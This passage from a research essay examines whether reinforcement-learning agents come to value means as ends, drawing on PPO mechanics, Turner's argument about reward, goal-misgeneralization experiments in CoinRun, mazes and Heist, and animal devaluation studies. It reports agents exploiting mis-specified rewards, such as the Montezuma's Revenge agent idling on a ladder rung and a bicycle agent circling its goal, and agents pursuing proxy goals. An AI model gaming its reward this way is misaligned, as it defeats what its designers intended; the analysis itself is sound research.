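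PPO usually cancels only part of the encouragement to leave the corridor immediately. Schulman and colleagues multiply each later error by a further factor λ for every step of delay, so an action's advantage is δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ and so on. If λ is 0.9, the step out of the corridor has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.656, or about 0.15, so the algorithm still slightly encourages it. Taking the key has an advantage of −0.81, so the algorithm discourages it after a single empty chest, without the one-episode delay in the table. The encouragement to leave the corridor also disappears as the value estimator learns that the chests are empty.

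Unlike a miser's love of money, which can sustain itself, a value estimate can substitute for reward only for a while, because training keeps correcting it against the rewards the agent receives.

### What freezing hides

That correction stops once the weights stop changing. After a thousand empty chests, the agent with a cached value and the agent that values keys for their own sake both still value the key at 0.9. Offered a key or a door worth 0.5, both choose the key every time. Continued learning would have distinguished them, so a frozen agent's persistence is not evidence for either description over the other.

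*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an agent whose training stops at deployment only selects actions from then on, whereas people keep learning what to aim for while they act. A planner with frozen weights can still change its behavior, but only if it can see that the chests are empty or remember finding them empty.

An agent with memory can also learn after its weights are frozen. One contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes two networks that must choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first is a simple feedforward network with no information about past rewards. It learns to pick the left lever, and if the rewards are swapped after training, it keeps picking left. The second is a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and it receives its history of rewards as input. If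 its training included such swaps, it may pick the wrong lever about five times and then switch, even with frozen weights. The number five is illustrative, but a network can learn a procedure for learning and run it with fixed weights. The CoinRun and maze agents had no memory of this kind, so they are like the first network.

A frozen agent that ignores useless keys may also be doing so without planning. Values attach to whole states, which can include the number of chests in view. If training often left the agent beside a key with no chests remaining, it would have learned a low value for that state and could ignore the key without working out that it was useless. Another contributor to the same discussion notes that agents without a model of their surroundings can still behave in a goal-directed way if their input or internal state includes the current goal and they generalize well from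 similar cases. A test is therefore more informative when the key is useless in a way the agent did not encounter in training.

### What PPO stores in the policy

The imagined agents choose by comparing values, but a policy trained by PPO does not use the value estimator when it acts. The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* introduces such policies.

The basic training signal for such a policy, as Schulman and colleagues describe it, is an average over many steps of

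A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability fastest. The advantage A determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. If the agent often does better than expected after stepping towards a key, training repeatedly raises the probability of that step. When the value estimator has caught up and predicts the reward correctly, the advantage falls to about 0 and these pushes stop. The tendency they built remains.

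So if training has cached anything in a finished PPO policy, it has cached tendencies to act. The policy might step towards a visible key with probability 0.98, but this number isn't an estimate of what the key is worth. An agent with cached values can compare a key worth 0.9 with an unfamiliar prize worth 0.95 once it has estimated the prize's value. A policy that has only tendencies can't make that comparison, although training may have taught it to respond sensibly to new combinations of objects. This makes the cached-value reading of the maze agent harder to distinguish from habit in Mill's sense.

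The value estimator can still leave features in the finished network. When the policy and the value estimator share part of a network, PPO adjusts the shared weights to improve both outputs. Learning to predict reward may therefore create internal features, such as one that responds to keys, which the policy then uses. An experimenter might find a signal in the finished network that rises near keys and that helped predict reward during training. The experimenter would still have to show that this signal drives the agent's moves, since it could affect only the value output.

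### Does the agent seek the reward itself?

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that the agent wants reward and takes the key as a means to it. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A person who was a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over eating the pizza without the signal.

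Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reinforce it whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever in the network led to that behaviour, which at first has to do with rubbish, bins and how to grasp things, and need not involve the button. Even if the robot later learned how the button works, it would have no obvious reason to press it, because training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button.

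Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. A technical objection cites proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the best possible policy, but these proofs assume that the agent tries everything. If it does, value spreads backwards from every rewarding state, as it spread from the chest to the key, until it guides the agent's choices wherever the agent starts. Turner points out that a drug on the other side of the world does not draw people who have never taken it, however rewarding it would be. Likewise, the key state's value would have stayed at 0 if the agent had never opened a chest.

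The contributor who described the recurrent network thinks Turner's conclusion is too broad even for algorithms like PPO. The training algorithm has no model of rewards and no plan for getting them, but it can produce a network that tracks which arm gives reward and switches accordingly. This shows that a policy can come to use reward as information and act to get more of it, but not that networks without such an input do so. The other reply from that discussion is that more capable agents will choose actions by predicting their future reward, and so will optimize reward. Its writer admits that people often don't seem to behave this way, for example when they sacrifice themselves for others, and suggests that people pursue reward badly. This explanation becomes hard to test if any behaviour can count as pursuing reward badly.

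Turner has since accepted that language models may be different, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen thoughts about it. A small network that starts from random weights and sees only pictures of a game has no such prior knowledge. The argument is fairly convincing for these agents, although Turner concedes that ordinary language may not capture what weight changes do.

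If it is right, we can't identify the agent's original end in the key example by looking at the reward. The value estimator predicted reward, and the training algorithm used the predictions, but neither fact means the policy was pursuing reward. The agent might still have fetched keys for the sake of the chests, but a number rising from 0 to 0.9 cannot establish that.

### When the designer rewards the means

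In all these cases the reward came only from the chest. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the reward function itself treats a means as an end. They write r for the reward that expresses what a person really wants, V* for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the reward that the agent actually receives. Leaving aside changes of scale and added constants, r̂ mixes the two when

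r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. A larger β means that more of the reward goes to states that merely promise something good.

They use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then the goal, where the reward is M, before it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. Each cycle then earns 19 over an average of 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for the intermediate state to 1. The same cycle would earn about 0.21 a step, but staying in the intermediate state would earn 1 a step, so an agent that maximizes the mistaken reward will stay there. By the person's own standard, it gets −1 a step,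 the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β leads to this result in their example if M is large enough and leaving the common state takes long enough. They also show how the mistake can arise without anyone deciding to reward a means. In one common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the algorithm is designed as if they judged only the rewards within the clip. With comparisons of single steps and enough data, the learned reward is V* plus a constant, so it measures how promising a state is instead of the reward received there.

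Their example from a real game is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In an earlier study by Ibarz and co-workers, an agent that learned from a reward function of this kind climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests that the function rewarded getting closer to the key. The agent could collect the reward for the top rung repeatedly, but completing the level would have ended the game and stopped all further reward. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition is probably too strict for settings like this, so the match with their theorem is informal.

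The reward function rewarded the ladder agent for reaching the top rung, so the agent did what its reward favoured and did not have to turn a means into an end. People's choices had already built the confusion between means and end into the reward function, even though the agent looks from the outside like a perfect case of a means that has become an end.

Suppose an agent that values the key state at 0.9 stands beside the key without taking it. Under ordinary value learning, each step of waiting produces a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, so training mildly discourages waiting. If the reward function instead gave a reward of 0.9 for every step beside the key, staying there forever would be worth 9 in discounted reward, while going on to the chest would be worth 1.8.

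Designers sometimes reward progress toward a goal because it speeds up learning, but this can teach an agent to pursue those rewards without reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that steered a simulated bicycle and received rewards for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, earning reward each time it approached and never arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a safer method in 1999. It adds reward when the agent moves to a state estimated to be more promising and subtracts reward when it moves to a less promising one. Over a complete circle, the additions and subtractions cancel, apart from the effect of discounting, so the agent no longer benefits from circling.

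## Behaviour when the reward is moved: CoinRun and the maze

Researchers usually look for a means that has become an end in a trained agent by moving the reward and seeing where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun and a maze, and they describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. For the test, the experimenters put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents had never seen a level with the coin placed this way, and they generally ran past it to the far end of the level. Repeating the training from different random starts gave the same result.

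An agent that pursues a proxy behaves differently from one that has broken down. In slides about the work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a breakdown by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's visual input, which ruins its play. When the coin is moved, the agent still gets past obstacles and enemies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a later study of how to prevent proxy pursuit, checks for this difference explicitly by also scoring its agents on the proxy goal, which it never uses in training. This is to make sure that a low reward comes from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence.

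*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier report on the same project, describes a test on another group's network, which Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had trained and published for *Understanding RL Vision*. That network also ran to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident. It had trained for about two billion steps, ten times as long, so more training on ordinary levels does not seem to help.

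Such accidents are common, which makes the raw scores misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper promotes a company's remedy, so they had a reason to stress how badly an agent trained without it does, but their result agrees with the others.

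Langosco and colleagues instead calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and found that even agents trained only with the coin at the far end missed it less often than that. If seeing the coin didn't affect what these agents did, the two rates should be about the same. Saying that they ignore the coin is therefore a slight exaggeration. Seeing it apparently changes their movements a little, in a way that makes them more likely to collect it. The comparison by Armstrong and colleagues can't isolate this effect, because their crude policy is blind to the coin and also worse at staying alive.

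This residual effect fits the view that the agent has several tendencies of different strengths, including a strong tendency to go right and a weak response to coins. It fits less well with the view that the agent's only goal is to reach the end of the level and that coins have become irrelevant to it.

### A few exceptions in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on some levels with the coin at the end and others with the coin placed randomly. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed moved coins much less often, and raising that percentage reduced misses further. A reader commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco estimated that training with 2% cut the frequency of misses to about a third of what it had been.

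A small number of exceptions can matter this much because running right and heading for coins earn the same reward on the other levels. On the exceptional levels, heading for coins earns more, which pushes training towards that behaviour.

jbkjr and Langosco suggest that when training includes no exceptions, the network's inductive biases favour running right because it is such a simple way of acting. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum note that came out of a conversation at a summer school, offers a similar idea. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's weights than a complicated one, so more settings of the weights will produce it, and training is more likely to find one of them. The note's writers had not tested this, and a commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more. The reader who commented on the 2% result also noticed that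 agents died or got stuck more often as randomly placed coins became more common. This gives the simplicity account some support, because it is what one would expect if chasing coins is harder to learn than running right.

If simplicity explains the behaviour, the agent need not have wanted the coin at an earlier stage. The 2% result also doesn't measure how firmly an established tendency persists, because each agent saw its mixture of levels during its original training.

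### Moving the cheese

The maze provides better evidence of skill than CoinRun. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins squares without making loops, so only one route connects any two squares. The route to the upper right corner often includes stretches that lead down or to the left. A mouse that went up or right whenever it could would soon get stuck in a dead end. The trained mouse reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, so its moves must have depended on the layout of the walls between it and the corner.

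However, reaching the corner does not show that the mouse could have reached the cheese anywhere else. If it had learned only how to reach corners, its failure to fetch the cheese might be partly due to a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the network to be capable of the intended task. They provisionally count it as capable if it could become good at the task with much less further training than learning from scratch would take. A test with frozen weights doesn't measure how quickly the network would learn.

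Langosco and colleagues also varied the position of the cheese during training, within a region in the upper right corner, and increased the size of that region from 1 to 16. (The network that Mini and colleagues examined had trained with the cheese in a 5×5 corner.) As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the experimenters, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

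This looks at odds with CoinRun, where exceptions in 2% of levels had a large effect. The exceptions may have been of different kinds. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward. But when the cheese is a few squares from the corner, heading for the corner brings the mouse close to the cheese, so it only has to respond to the cheese at the end. Training would then favour going towards the corner and turning to the cheese when it is near. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it would account for agents that go to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

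### Colour or shape

In a second version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on position to find it. In the test, the agent could go to either a red diagonal line or a yellow gem. It sometimes got stuck in a corner, but it went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In the earlier version by jbkjr and Langosco, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

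This behaviour is not clearly a mistake, because training did not indicate whether the object's colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only by assuming that the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

This experiment contains nothing that could have been a means. Going to the corner was at least a way to get the cheese, but an object's yellowness is one of the features by which the agent could recognize it, not a way of reaching it. Yet, as in the other experiments, the agent skilfully pursues one of two things that always went together in training. Since this can happen where no means was involved, seeing it in CoinRun or the first maze does not show that a means has become an end there. The deflationary reading, on which the network responds to a feature that predicted reward, covers all three cases.

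Moving the reward provides no evidence that the mouse wants the corner while the other agent only responds to yellow. Such a difference is still possible, because similar behaviour may have different causes.

### The value estimator and the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent's value estimator had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

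They also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. In the resulting maps, the wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat the maps with caution because it was often hard to understand why an object seemed to raise or lower the estimate. They also allow that the coin may have had some influence.

So the value estimator misgeneralizes too, predicting a reward at the end of a level even when the coin is somewhere else. This seems to support the cached-value reading, but another experiment casts doubt on it.

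Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent went through the wall and continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent that steered by these estimates would have stopped at the peak, or turned back when the estimate fell.

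The policy doesn't use the value estimator to choose actions, so the two can disagree, and ordinary training would have done nothing to make them agree at this point. On the way to the wall, moving right brought the agent closer to the coin, so training reinforced moving right. At the wall, the agent touched the coin and the episode ended, so the agent never had to learn to stop and was never on the other side.

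If training had continued with the permeable wall, PPO could have used the value estimates to correct the policy. Suppose the estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the prediction error for stepping through the wall would be 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, and PPO would make that step less likely. In a frozen agent, the same fall in the estimate does not change the policy.

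A defender of the cached-value reading can reply that the value estimates shaped the policy during training. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that the agent now acts on an estimate of how good the end of the level is. The policy's own layers might also contain some evaluation separate from the value estimator's output. The permeable-wall result can't rule this out, but it does show that the only value anyone has measured does not direct the agent's final steps.

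### Which target?

Langosco and colleagues prefer "move right" to "move to the wall" as a description of the policy, and the main reason they give is that the agent can pass through the wall. This is not quite decisive, since an agent aiming for the wall might still run through it if it had never learned to stop.

Other descriptions of the agent's target still fit this behaviour. An agent aiming for the furthest point to the right would also go through the wall, because the wall would no longer be the furthest point. Jacob Hilton, commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. This is consistent with the permeable wall if "the end" means as far right as the agent can get.

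*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* notes in a footnote that an agent that always travels right and one that seeks the end of the level might move in different directions if they did not start at the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than the right edge.

### What a CoinRun network responds to

All these tests assume that the agent sees the coin it passes. Hilton and colleagues used attribution to examine what their network detects. This technique divides an output, here the value estimate, among the internal signals that contributed to it. One layer contained signals that responded to recognizable things in the game, including coins, enemies, buzzsaws, platform edges and long left-facing walls. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it.

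To check that such signals affected behaviour, they edited the network's weights to remove the one for buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws themselves invisible to the original network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. They did the same for enemies moving left, but not for coins or walls. The network evidently registers coins in ordinary levels, but these experiments don't show whether its signal for coins affects where it goes.

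Even the coin's effect on the value estimate is ambiguous in ordinary levels, because every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with similar results.

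When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with randomly placed coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. They found no signal that picked out coins wherever they were, though several responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. They concluded that the network's response to the coin depended on the coin's surroundings, but they couldn't determine how.

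In his comment, Hilton cautioned that the network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into a corner of the picture, but tested on the Procgen version, which leaves it out. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. He also said that a moved coin might add less to the estimate either because the signal for coins was weaker or because an equally strong signal had less effect on the estimate. He guessed that both were true.

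This distinction matters because if the network does not recognise a coin in the middle of a level as a coin, the agent's running past it is only weak evidence of whether the agent wants coins.

Some evidence suggests that recognition is part of the problem. Hilton and colleagues found that the value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as coins always were in training. They also note that coins never appeared in the left half of the picture during training. The game keeps the agent in the centre, and the coin was always ahead of it. If the picture was arranged in the same way for the agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the coin behind it was in a part of the screen where no coin had appeared in training.

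Agents collect visible coins more often than invisible ones, so they must be at least partly able to recognize a moved coin. But the test is less fair than it looks to a human viewer, who recognizes the moved coin immediately.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed the calculation that Langosco and colleagues use in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It compares two explanations of a path τ: an agent pursued a goal, perhaps with some mistakes, or a device followed a fixed rule. If the two explanations start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

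P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

where p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are, as before, the path's average probabilities under the two explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a small grid with coloured balloons in it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured describing it as an agent. It still did so when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation favoured describing it as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall-following path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

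Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation to paths they constructed on a 20×20 grid to imitate four kinds of behaviour, not to the CoinRun agent or the mouse. The table gives the results. A smaller negative logarithm means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Constructed behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
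| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, which imitates the mouse, the two logarithms differ by 15.9, so the path is about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. In the third row, which imitates a failure of capability, the path is slightly more probable under the device explanation.

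The calculation thus separates the two kinds of failure as intended, but under favourable conditions. The experimenters built goal-seeking into the path in the second row by making it the shortest route to the old goal, and the goals they considered included every accessible square.

The devices were also weak alternatives to the goal explanation, because each one reacted only to the type of square in front of it and had no information about its position on the grid. The real mouse's network receives a picture of the maze, and a fixed rule with that much information could also lead the mouse to the corner. Whether the goal explanation would still be more probable depends on how much prior probability such rules are given.

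For CoinRun, the calculation could favour either an agent or a device. "Keep going right and jump over obstacles" is a short rule, similar to the rule for following walls. If the calculation favoured a device, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition published with it. The mouse is a stronger candidate for an agent because the directions it has to take change with every maze.

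Even a clear result that a system is an agent would not settle whether it wants anything. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. They acknowledge that the calculated probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. It measures how useful it is to describe something as pursuing a goal, which is enough to show that the thing has a desire only on some theories of desire.

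### Shields and needless questions

The companion study by Shah and colleagues adds cases in which the reward stays in place and something else changes. The observations of the agent that followed its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order included its past reward. It could in principle have used this information to switch to another order when it was doing badly, but it did not.

In another of their games, the agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it had never been rewarded for collecting them. It still behaved partly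 as intended, and its preference for shields was not absolute. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced play without monsters during training, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

Unlike the corner of a maze, a shield is a real means, and so are the keys that other agents go on collecting when they already have enough. The agent's pursuit of shields need not mean that it has come to want them for themselves, because a useless means can easily persist, as a third example in the same study shows. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, a prompt with ten examples, each containing a request for the values of two unknowns followed by the evaluation of an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

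In the examples, asking questions was a means of finding the answer, and Gopher kept asking when there was nothing to find out. It learned this only from the pattern of the ten examples, with no reward and no change to its weights. Few people would conclude that Gopher had come to value questions for their own sake, and the agent that collects unneeded shields may likewise be continuing a pattern that always worked before.

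## Tests in which a means stops being useful: animals and key-collecting agents

A rat that presses a lever for food poses much the same problem as an agent that collects shields. It may press because it wants the food and expects the lever to bring it, or because seeing the lever has come to trigger pressing regardless of the result. Nobody can tell which explanation is right while the food is good. In a devaluation test, psychologists therefore make the food worthless to the rat, then check whether it still presses the lever before it has had any chance to relearn.

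### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) first reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and gave the control group an aversion to the other food.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method for creating the aversion. The rats eat the food and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings, they eat less of the food. In the test that followed, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived. Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had come to dislike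 the free food.

Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have kept some link between the lever and the particular food it had delivered. Pressing had never produced that food after the rats developed the aversion, so a cached value for pressing would have stayed high. To that extent, the rats were pressing the lever as a means.

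The test has to run without food because a rat that presses and gets something disgusting will soon stop, whatever made it press. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned which of two levers to press for each signal. When no food was given, rats with an aversion to the sugar pellets pressed as much as the others. Once the pellets came back, the averse rats pressed less. If the experimenters had run only the rewarded test, they would have concluded that these rats had been pressing to get the pellets.

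### Practice and habit

In 1982 Adams trained some rats to press a lever for food 100 times and others 500 times, then made some rats in each group dislike the food. In a later test, the rats with 100 presses of training pressed less if they disliked the food, but those with 500 pressed just as much whether or not they disliked it.

This result doesn't show whether the well-practised rats had come to want to press for its own sake or were pressing out of habit, because they would have carried on in either case. Psychologists usually draw the weaker conclusion that it was a habit, meaning that the surroundings now triggered the press without any thought of the food.

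Long practice does not reliably produce the effect either. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where food depended on the number of presses. The rats stayed sensitive to the food's value, and their sensitivity seemed to grow with training. Dickinson has suggested that habits form when an animal experiences little correlation between how fast it works and how often it is rewarded. On these schedules, faster pressing brings more food, which could explain why the rats did not form a habit.

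The human evidence is also mixed. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, more repetition did not make people respond more habitually, though they said responding felt more automatic. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes experiments in which participants spent three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, with its value unchanged, they cut back as much as people with less training.

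Some apparent habits may also come from a flawed test. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that if experimenters don't make the outcome bad enough, an animal or person who still wants it will seem to be acting out of habit. It also describes experiments by Hardwick and co-workers, who taught people four responses to four signals and then switched two of the responses. People with four days of practice made more habitual errors than people with one session, but only when they had little time to prepare. With more time, they corrected themselves.

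Because the results are mixed, practice alone is a poor reason to call a game-playing agent's behaviour a habit, even though the agent has had far more practice than any of these rats. The experiments on time pressure suggest a different reason for caution. A feedforward network does the same amount of computation before every move, so it cannot take longer over a surprising situation, as a person can. It may therefore give responses that a person with a moment to think would have suppressed.

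### Two actions in a row

Getting a key and then opening a chest with it is a sequence of two actions, and Balleine and colleagues tested a similar sequence in rats. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or do the two in the reverse order, to get a drink. The drink was water during training and then sugar water for one session. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, which earlier experiments had found was too late to make rats dislike the sugar water.

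The next day, with no drink available, the immediately injected rats performed the last action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often. Someone who watched only the first action would have concluded that the immediate injections had not put the rats off the sugar.

A second experiment suggests that habit wasn't the reason. This time all the rats got the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the others. Balleine and colleagues think an action some way from the reward depends on the value the animal has experienced, so a rat has to taste the sugar after its illness to find out that it now dislikes it. The last action depends on a more direct response to the sugar, which the illness changes immediately.

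Tasting the sugar could have this effect only if the rats still connected the first action with the sugar. They had been performing that action as a means while missing a fact about the end. Similarly, an agent that fetches a useless key may be missing a fact rather than valuing keys as an end.

### Raccoons and pigeons

Some animals do seem attached to the means itself. In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial displays, described a raccoon they had taught to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. The raccoon had trouble letting go of even one coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and the Brelands gave up the display. The rubbing got worse with time, even though it brought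 no food and delayed the raccoon's reward.

This looks much more like Mill's miser than anything a rat does at a lever. The coin was a real means to food, the raccoon held on to it even when that meant losing food, and further experience strengthened the behaviour. The Brelands, however, thought that the trained behaviour had drifted towards raccoons' instinct to rub and dip their natural food. If so, the raccoon was treating the coin as if it were food and had not come to value it as a coin.

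Psychologists have studied a related behaviour, sign-tracking, in which an animal approaches the cue for a reward instead of the reward itself. If a disc lights up shortly before food arrives, a pigeon will usually start to peck the disc, even though pecking doesn't bring the food. In one experiment by Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins, pigeons ran to a light at one end of a long box when it signalled food at the other end, and often got back too late to eat. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams arranged for a peck at the disc to cancel the food, and many of their pigeons kept pecking.

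The light is a correlate of the food, like the corner of the maze, so sign-tracking shows that an animal can pursue something that was never a means, even when doing so loses it food. It also shows that this pursuit can persist while the animal continues to learn. Unlike a frozen agent, the pigeons had every opportunity to learn that pecking had this effect.

Neither case carries over easily to a trained network, because a network that starts from random weights has no instinct for handling food, and PPO makes actions less likely when they lose reward. Still, the animals show what stronger evidence would look like. An agent that kept giving up reward to collect keys, long after it could have learned that they brought nothing, would be comparable to the pigeons.

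### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett suggested a test of this kind for artificial agents in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. Keys and chests are scattered through a maze, each key opens one chest, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

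Suppose a training level has 4 keys and 8 chests. The agent can open at most 4 chests, and each key it leaves behind means one fewer chest opened. Each chest it opens uses up one key, so there are always 4 more unopened chests than unused keys, and no key is ever useless. In a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, the first 4 keys are as useful as before, but the other 4 are useless.

Langosco and colleagues report that the trained agent "routinely" went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It also "occasionally" tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and it could spend the rest of the episode on this while chests remained unopened. They give no counts for either behavior. They plot the agent's reward, which was much lower in the test than in training, but the difference is hard to interpret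 on its own because the number of chests the agent could open may have differed between the two.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. It suggests that training may have favoured this because keys provide a more frequent signal than chests. An agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest, and it may pick up keys it never uses. Since keys never earned a reward, their frequency could have affected training only through something like the value estimator.

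The test changed whether one more key would lead to one more chest, but left the chests as valuable as before. It is therefore closer to the human experiments in which the reward stayed the same and pressing stopped producing it than to spoiling a rat's food. The agent could in principle see the change, since the screen showed both the remaining chests and the keys it held. But it would have had to compare the two numbers, and nothing in training had required this. As long as every key has a chest, an agent that takes every key behaves the same as one that takes a key only when there is a chest for it.

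The agent's chase after the keys in its inventory display is the most revealing part of the experiment. A miser wants to have money, but this agent already had the keys it was chasing. Its behaviour fits a network that moves towards anything on the screen that looks like a key. Training had so many chests that the agent would seldom have carried many keys for long, so it had little chance to learn that the pictures in the corner were different from keys it could collect. The agent may instead want keys and mistake the display for more of them, as a cat that paws at birds on a television still wants birds. In that case, the chase is evidence of a mistake about where keys are, and doesn't show why the agent goes after them.

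### Keys before the gem

A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied an agent in the original Heist game. A level can have up to three locked doors, blue, green and red, each with its own key. The agent has to collect the keys in that order because each door blocks the way to the next key or to the gem. It earns the reward by reaching the gem. Some levels have no locks or keys, and there the agent just goes to the gem.

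The student trained a small network with PPO for about 800 million steps, and it learned to reach the gem nearly every time. The test maze was shaped like a cross and had no locks, and each arm held either the gem or one of the three keys. The agent went for the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though it could have walked straight to the gem.

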